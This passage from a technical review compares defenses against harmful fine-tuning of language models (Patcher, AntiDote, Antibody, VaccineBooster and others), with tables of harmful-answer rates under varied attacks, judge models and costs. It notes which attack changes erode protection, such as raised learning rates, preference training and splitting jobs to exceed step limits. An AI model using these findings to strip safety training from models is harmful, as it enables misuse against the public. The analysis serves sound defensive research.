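Patcher's designers mainly tested Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model that they had first trained to follow instructions but not to refuse. Their default attack trains all the weights for 2,000 steps at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, on 200 harmful BeaverTails examples and 800 math problems. A judge model, Qwen3-Max, rates each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counts as harmful. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers, averaged over prompts from AdvBench, BeaverTails and HEx-PHI. Each row after the first changes one part of the default attack, except the last, which changes two.

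| Attack | Ordinary alignment | Vaccine | Booster | TAR | Patcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 51.1 | 64.3 | 54.9 | 88.1 | 20.9 |
| Learning rate $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | 57.3 | 64.9 | 58.3 | 89.4 | 44.7 |
| Learning rate $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | 79.9 | 68.3 | 82.4 | 90.4 | 64.4 |
| Learning rate $10^{-4}$ | 70.2 | 77.3 | 69.7 | 80.4 | 59.1 |
| RMSProp optimizer | 55.7 | 63.5 | 55.1 | 88.3 | 44.9 |
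| General instructions in place of mathematics | 48.8 | 70.9 | 70.7 | 85.2 | 42.8 |
| Preference training, then ordinary fine-tuning | 40.7 | 82.6 | 71.3 | 84.0 | 42.1 |
| LoRA of rank 32, learning rate $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | 67.5 | 78.7 | 62.7 | Not tested | 61.0 |

Patcher outperforms ordinary alignment by 30 points against the default attack. Doubling the learning rate cuts this advantage to 13 points, and replacing the mathematics with general instructions cuts it to 6. The simulated attacks all used a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, so much of the protection seems to depend on the attacker choosing a similar one. The advantage disappears under the preference-training attack, which teaches the model to prefer a harmful answer to its own refusal. Only the default-attack results are averaged over several seeds, so small differences under the other attacks may be due to chance.

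Patcher's advantage weakened as its designers enlarged the attack dataset, but stayed roughly constant as they added more steps on the same data. They also tried an attack with an optimizer called Muon, but it was too weak to test either model. Afterward, the Patcher model gave 4.0% harmful answers and the ordinarily aligned model gave only 7.1%. These results don't support the designers' conclusion that Muon is no threat.

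Patcher also reduced harmful answers on larger models, but more remained than on smaller ones. It lowered the share of harmful answers after the default attack from 54.4% to 28.2% on Qwen3-4B and from 76.8% to 46.0% on Llama-3-8B.

The choice of judge matters even more than most of these changes. The paper's headline claim is that Patcher reduces harmful answers by 67.5%, 53.4% and 54.8% on the three sets of prompts. These are relative reductions from ordinary alignment, scored by Qwen3-Max. Four other judge models rated answers after the same attack, and with them the average reduction was only 22% to 27%:

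| Judge | Ordinary alignment | Vaccine | Booster | Patcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 51.1 | 64.3 | 54.9 | 20.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.6 | 49.6 | 38.2 | 16.9 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 21.4 | 51.5 | 35.1 | 15.7 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 13.5 | 36.1 | 24.5 | 10.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 15.5 | 41.2 | 27.6 | 11.5 |

Patcher does best with every judge, but its lead over ordinary alignment falls from 30 points to between 3 and 6. Its designers also asked a student to label 650 answers by hand. The student agreed with 74% to 81% of Qwen3-Max's harmful labels, depending on the prompt set. This supports using Qwen3-Max as a rough measure, but the results aren't separated by defense, so they can't show which judge measures Patcher's lead accurately.

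### The older defenses as baselines

In these reruns, Vaccine and TAR did worse than ordinary alignment against the default attack, and Booster did no better. The comparison may be unfair to TAR, because Patcher's designers limited TAR's training to 250 updates to match the other methods' budgets. The weak Muon attack left the ordinarily aligned model at 7.1%, but Vaccine at 27.7% and TAR at 52.1%, which suggests that Vaccine and TAR were less safe to begin with. Their high scores may therefore partly reflect poor refusals before the attack rather than the effect of the attack itself.

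The Antibody paper also reran Vaccine and Booster, but as defenses for a fine-tuning service. It trained a LoRA on Llama-2-7B for 20 epochs at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, using 1,000 examples, 20% of them harmful. It also removed the overlap between the alignment, attack and test data that Qi and colleagues had found in earlier work. When the fine-tuning task was film reviews, 36.3% of answers were harmful with ordinary alignment, 44.2% with Vaccine and 14.3% with Booster. When the task was mathematics, the rates were 23.9%, 23.6% and 9.1%.

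Booster therefore still helped in roughly the setting it was designed for, but it gave no benefit when the attacker trained all the weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B at the same learning rate. The models and data also differed, so the switch from LoRA to full fine-tuning may not be the only reason for the difference.

### AntiDote's generated attacks

*AntiDote* (Sanyal, Ray and Mandal, 2026) assumes an attacker who has the weights and can fine-tune all of them. It is unrelated to the similarly named Antidote, a method by Huang and colleagues that removes harmful weights after fine-tuning.

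AntiDote trains the defended model and a hypernetwork, a network that outputs weights for another network, against each other. The hypernetwork takes the model's activations as input and generates a LoRA patch meant to make the model unsafe. The model trains to keep preferring safe answers with the patch attached. It trains on ordinary tasks without the patch, so that learning to resist attacks interferes less with its other abilities. As the model improves, the hypernetwork has to generate new patches, which should expose the model to more varied attacks than a fixed simulation would.

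A LoRA patch can't represent every change that full fine-tuning can make. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a patch of rank 16 has about 131,000 adjustable numbers, while full fine-tuning can adjust all 16.8 million. So a model that resists generated LoRA patches may not resist full fine-tuning.

Sanyal and colleagues report that AntiDote is up to 27.4% more robust than earlier tamper-resistance and unlearning methods across 52 attacks. These include jailbreak prompts, manipulation of the model's activations, and direct changes to its weights. A defense could do well on such a collection mainly by resisting prompts, so the 27.4% figure is weak evidence of resistance to harmful fine-tuning. It is also a best case, and resistance to the strongest weight attack would be more informative.

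### Antibody with and without the provider

The alignment stage of *Antibody* extends Booster in two ways. It adjusts the strength of Booster's penalty at each step and turns it off when ordinary refusal training is already flattening the harmful loss enough. It also simulates one step of harmful fine-tuning and trains the resulting model to give a generic refusal.

The other stage takes place while the provider fine-tunes the model on a customer's data. For each example with prompt $x_i$ and answer $y_i$, the provider compares the probability of the customer's answer with that of a generic refusal $y_r$:

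$$r_i = \log\frac{p(y_i \mid x_i;\theta)}{p(y_r \mid x_i;\theta)}, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\tau}}.$$

The weight $w_i$ determines how much the example affects the update, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the weights differ. In a hypothetical batch of two examples with $\tau = 1$, a math problem with $r = 2$ would get 99.3% of the weight and a harmful request with $r = -3$ would get 0.7%.

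Antibody's designers added its parts one at a time, so the effects of the two stages can be separated. The table gives results for the mathematics test described above.

| Method | Harmful answers (%) | Mathematics accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary alignment | 23.9 | 10.9 |
| With the adjusted flatness penalty | 13.0 | 16.0 |
| With reweighting as well | 4.4 | 13.8 |
| With the refusal term as well (full Antibody) | 1.2 | 15.1 |

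The flatness penalty alone did worse here than ordinary Booster, which scored 9.1%. But on a news-classification task, adjusting Booster's penalty lowered harmful answers from 15.9% to 9.0%.

Someone who downloads the weights won't run the reweighting, so Zloczower and colleagues treat only the alignment stage as a defense for open weights. The closest test of that stage under stronger attacks used Booster with the refusal term and without reweighting. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers after fine-tuning on different numbers of examples, 20% of which were harmful.

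| Examples | Booster | Booster with the refusal term |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 9.1 | 5.3 |
| 1,500 | 31.8 | 28.9 |
| 2,000 | 39.5 | 41.8 |
| 2,500 | 44.5 | 48.5 |

The refusal term helped with datasets of 1,000 and 1,500 examples but made results slightly worse with larger ones. This test left out the adjusted penalty, but it gives no reason to expect Antibody's weights to withstand a strong attack after the provider releases them.

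With both stages in place, Antibody kept harmful answers below 10% as training grew from 10 epochs to 100, while Booster's rose sharply. Antibody also withstood higher learning rates than Booster did, but its harmful answers began to increase substantially at $10^{-4}$. Its designers acknowledge that it isn't robust to large learning rates. A provider can avoid such rates unless a customer's task needs them, but it has less control over the kind of task. After 100 epochs of training on general instructions, 24.2% of Antibody's answers were harmful, compared with 11.4% for Lisa, an older defense that acts during fine-tuning.

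### Whether combined defenses reinforce each other

The Antibody paper also tested a model aligned with Booster and then fine-tuned with Lisa. On Llama-2-7B, the share of harmful answers, averaged over film reviews, news and mathematics, was 13.1% with Booster alone, 16.6% with Lisa alone and 1.8% with both. The full Antibody method reached 1.3%, so combining the two existing methods gave nearly as much protection. On Gemma-2-9B, the combination did better than Antibody, with 2.7% compared with 4.7%.

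VaccineBooster, from Akram and colleagues, combines Vaccine and Booster in the alignment stage. It uses the same form of update as Booster, in which $\lambda$ weights the correction from a simulated harmful step, but it computes the refusal gradient with Vaccine's perturbation added to the embeddings.

The results don't clearly show that the defenses reinforce each other. The combined model had the best moderation score but kept fewer refusals than either Booster or Vaccine alone (20% compared with 30% for Vaccine). Akram and colleagues calculate that a gap at least as large as the one between the combined model and Booster would arise by chance 35% of the time.

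Increasing the embedding perturbation $\rho$ from 0.5 to 4 lowered the moderation score from 0.340 to 0.221, which is the clearest evidence that one component mattered. Refusals showed no consistent trend as $\rho$ or $\lambda$ changed. Booster's part may have had so little visible effect because $\lambda$ was very small. Akram and colleagues used 0.001, whereas Patcher's designers searched between 5 and 30 for Booster and chose 10. Unless the harmful gradients are enormous, a weight of 0.001 nearly turns off Booster's correction. The "Booster alone" model may then have been close to an ordinarily aligned one, and the experiment may hardly have tested the combination.

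All these results come from one kind of attack, a LoRA trained for one epoch on 500 harmful examples at a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$. Akram and colleagues didn't vary the learning rate, training length or data, so they can't say whether the combination would withstand a stronger attack.

### Costs and outside tests

The table compares the attacks and costs that each team reports. "Ordinary" means ordinary alignment.

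| Defense | Strongest attacks tested | Effect on ability | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patcher | Full fine-tuning at up to $10^{-4}$, other optimizers and losses, LoRA | General-knowledge accuracy after fine-tuning on general instructions: 41.9%, ordinary 35.7% | 2.25 hours, or 1.55 in parallel; ordinary 1.00 |
| AntiDote | Direct attacks on the weights, among 52 attacks of several kinds | Loss of less than 0.5% on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics | Described as efficient |
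| Antibody, both stages | LoRA for up to 100 epochs, and learning rates including $10^{-4}$ | Mathematics accuracy after fine-tuning: 15.1%, ordinary 10.9% | Alignment: 5.8 hours, ordinary 1.0. Each customer's job: 0.46 hours, ordinary 0.26 |
| VaccineBooster | LoRA, 500 harmful examples, one epoch | Not measured | About four forward and backward passes per step, ordinary one |

Parallel Patcher saves time by using more hardware. It needs 91 gigabytes of memory in total, compared with 44 for the sequential version and 35 for ordinary alignment. With Antibody, the provider runs the longer alignment only once, but the reweighting adds computation to every customer's job.

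The accuracy figures for Patcher and Antibody were measured after fine-tuning, so they mainly show that customers can still adapt the defended models. They don't measure how much ability the defense removed before fine-tuning, and that loss was TAR's main problem. Patcher's designers did find that setting $\alpha$ to 1, which means training only with the attack vector added, could make the model's answers incoherent.

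Published tests of these four defenses by other teams are hard to find. Zloczower and colleagues include AntiDote and Antibody in their survey but not in their experiments. The Patcher paper discusses AntiDote (spelled "Antidote" there) but doesn't test it. For now, the evidence for each new defense comes from its developers, who could tune it against the attacks they tested.

### The value of delay

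A defense that only delays an attack can still prevent some harm, because not every attacker will pay for a longer run. Let $F(b)$ be the share of would-be attackers who can spend less than $b$. If the defense raises the cost of a successful attack from $c_u$ to $c_d$, the share it stops is

$$F(c_d) - F(c_u).$$

The value of delaying an attack depends on how many attackers could afford it without the defense but not with it. Raising the cost from 1 dollar to 10 would probably stop only people with little interest in the attack. For a much larger model, the same tenfold delay might raise the cost from 50,000 dollars to 500,000 and stop most attackers. Delay can also protect customers who damage a model by accident, since they have no reason to keep training after their task is done.

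But this calculation assumes that attackers act independently. With open weights, one successful attacker can publish the harmful model, and everyone else can download it without paying for an attack. So the defense has to stop the best-funded attacker willing to share the result, not the average one.

The attacker also chooses the number of training steps after the defense is in place, as Zloczower and colleagues stress, so a defender who prepares for 1,000 steps can't respond when an attacker runs 2,000. They cite Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, who observed that few realistic attackers can run 100 iterations but not 1,000.

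Patcher's results suggest that simulating extremely long attacks may not be enough to protect a model, even if its developer has far more computing power than most attackers. Patcher greatly reduces the computation these simulations need, but its gains diminished beyond 300 simulated steps, and an attacker could overcome much of the protection by doubling the learning rate, which requires no extra computation.

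In a fine-tuning service, the provider has the final say over the training budget. If a defense holds for 3,000 steps under the permitted settings and the provider stops every job at 2,000, delaying the attack is as good as preventing it for that job. The provider also has to add up the steps from repeated jobs on the same model, or a customer could exceed the limit by submitting several short ones.
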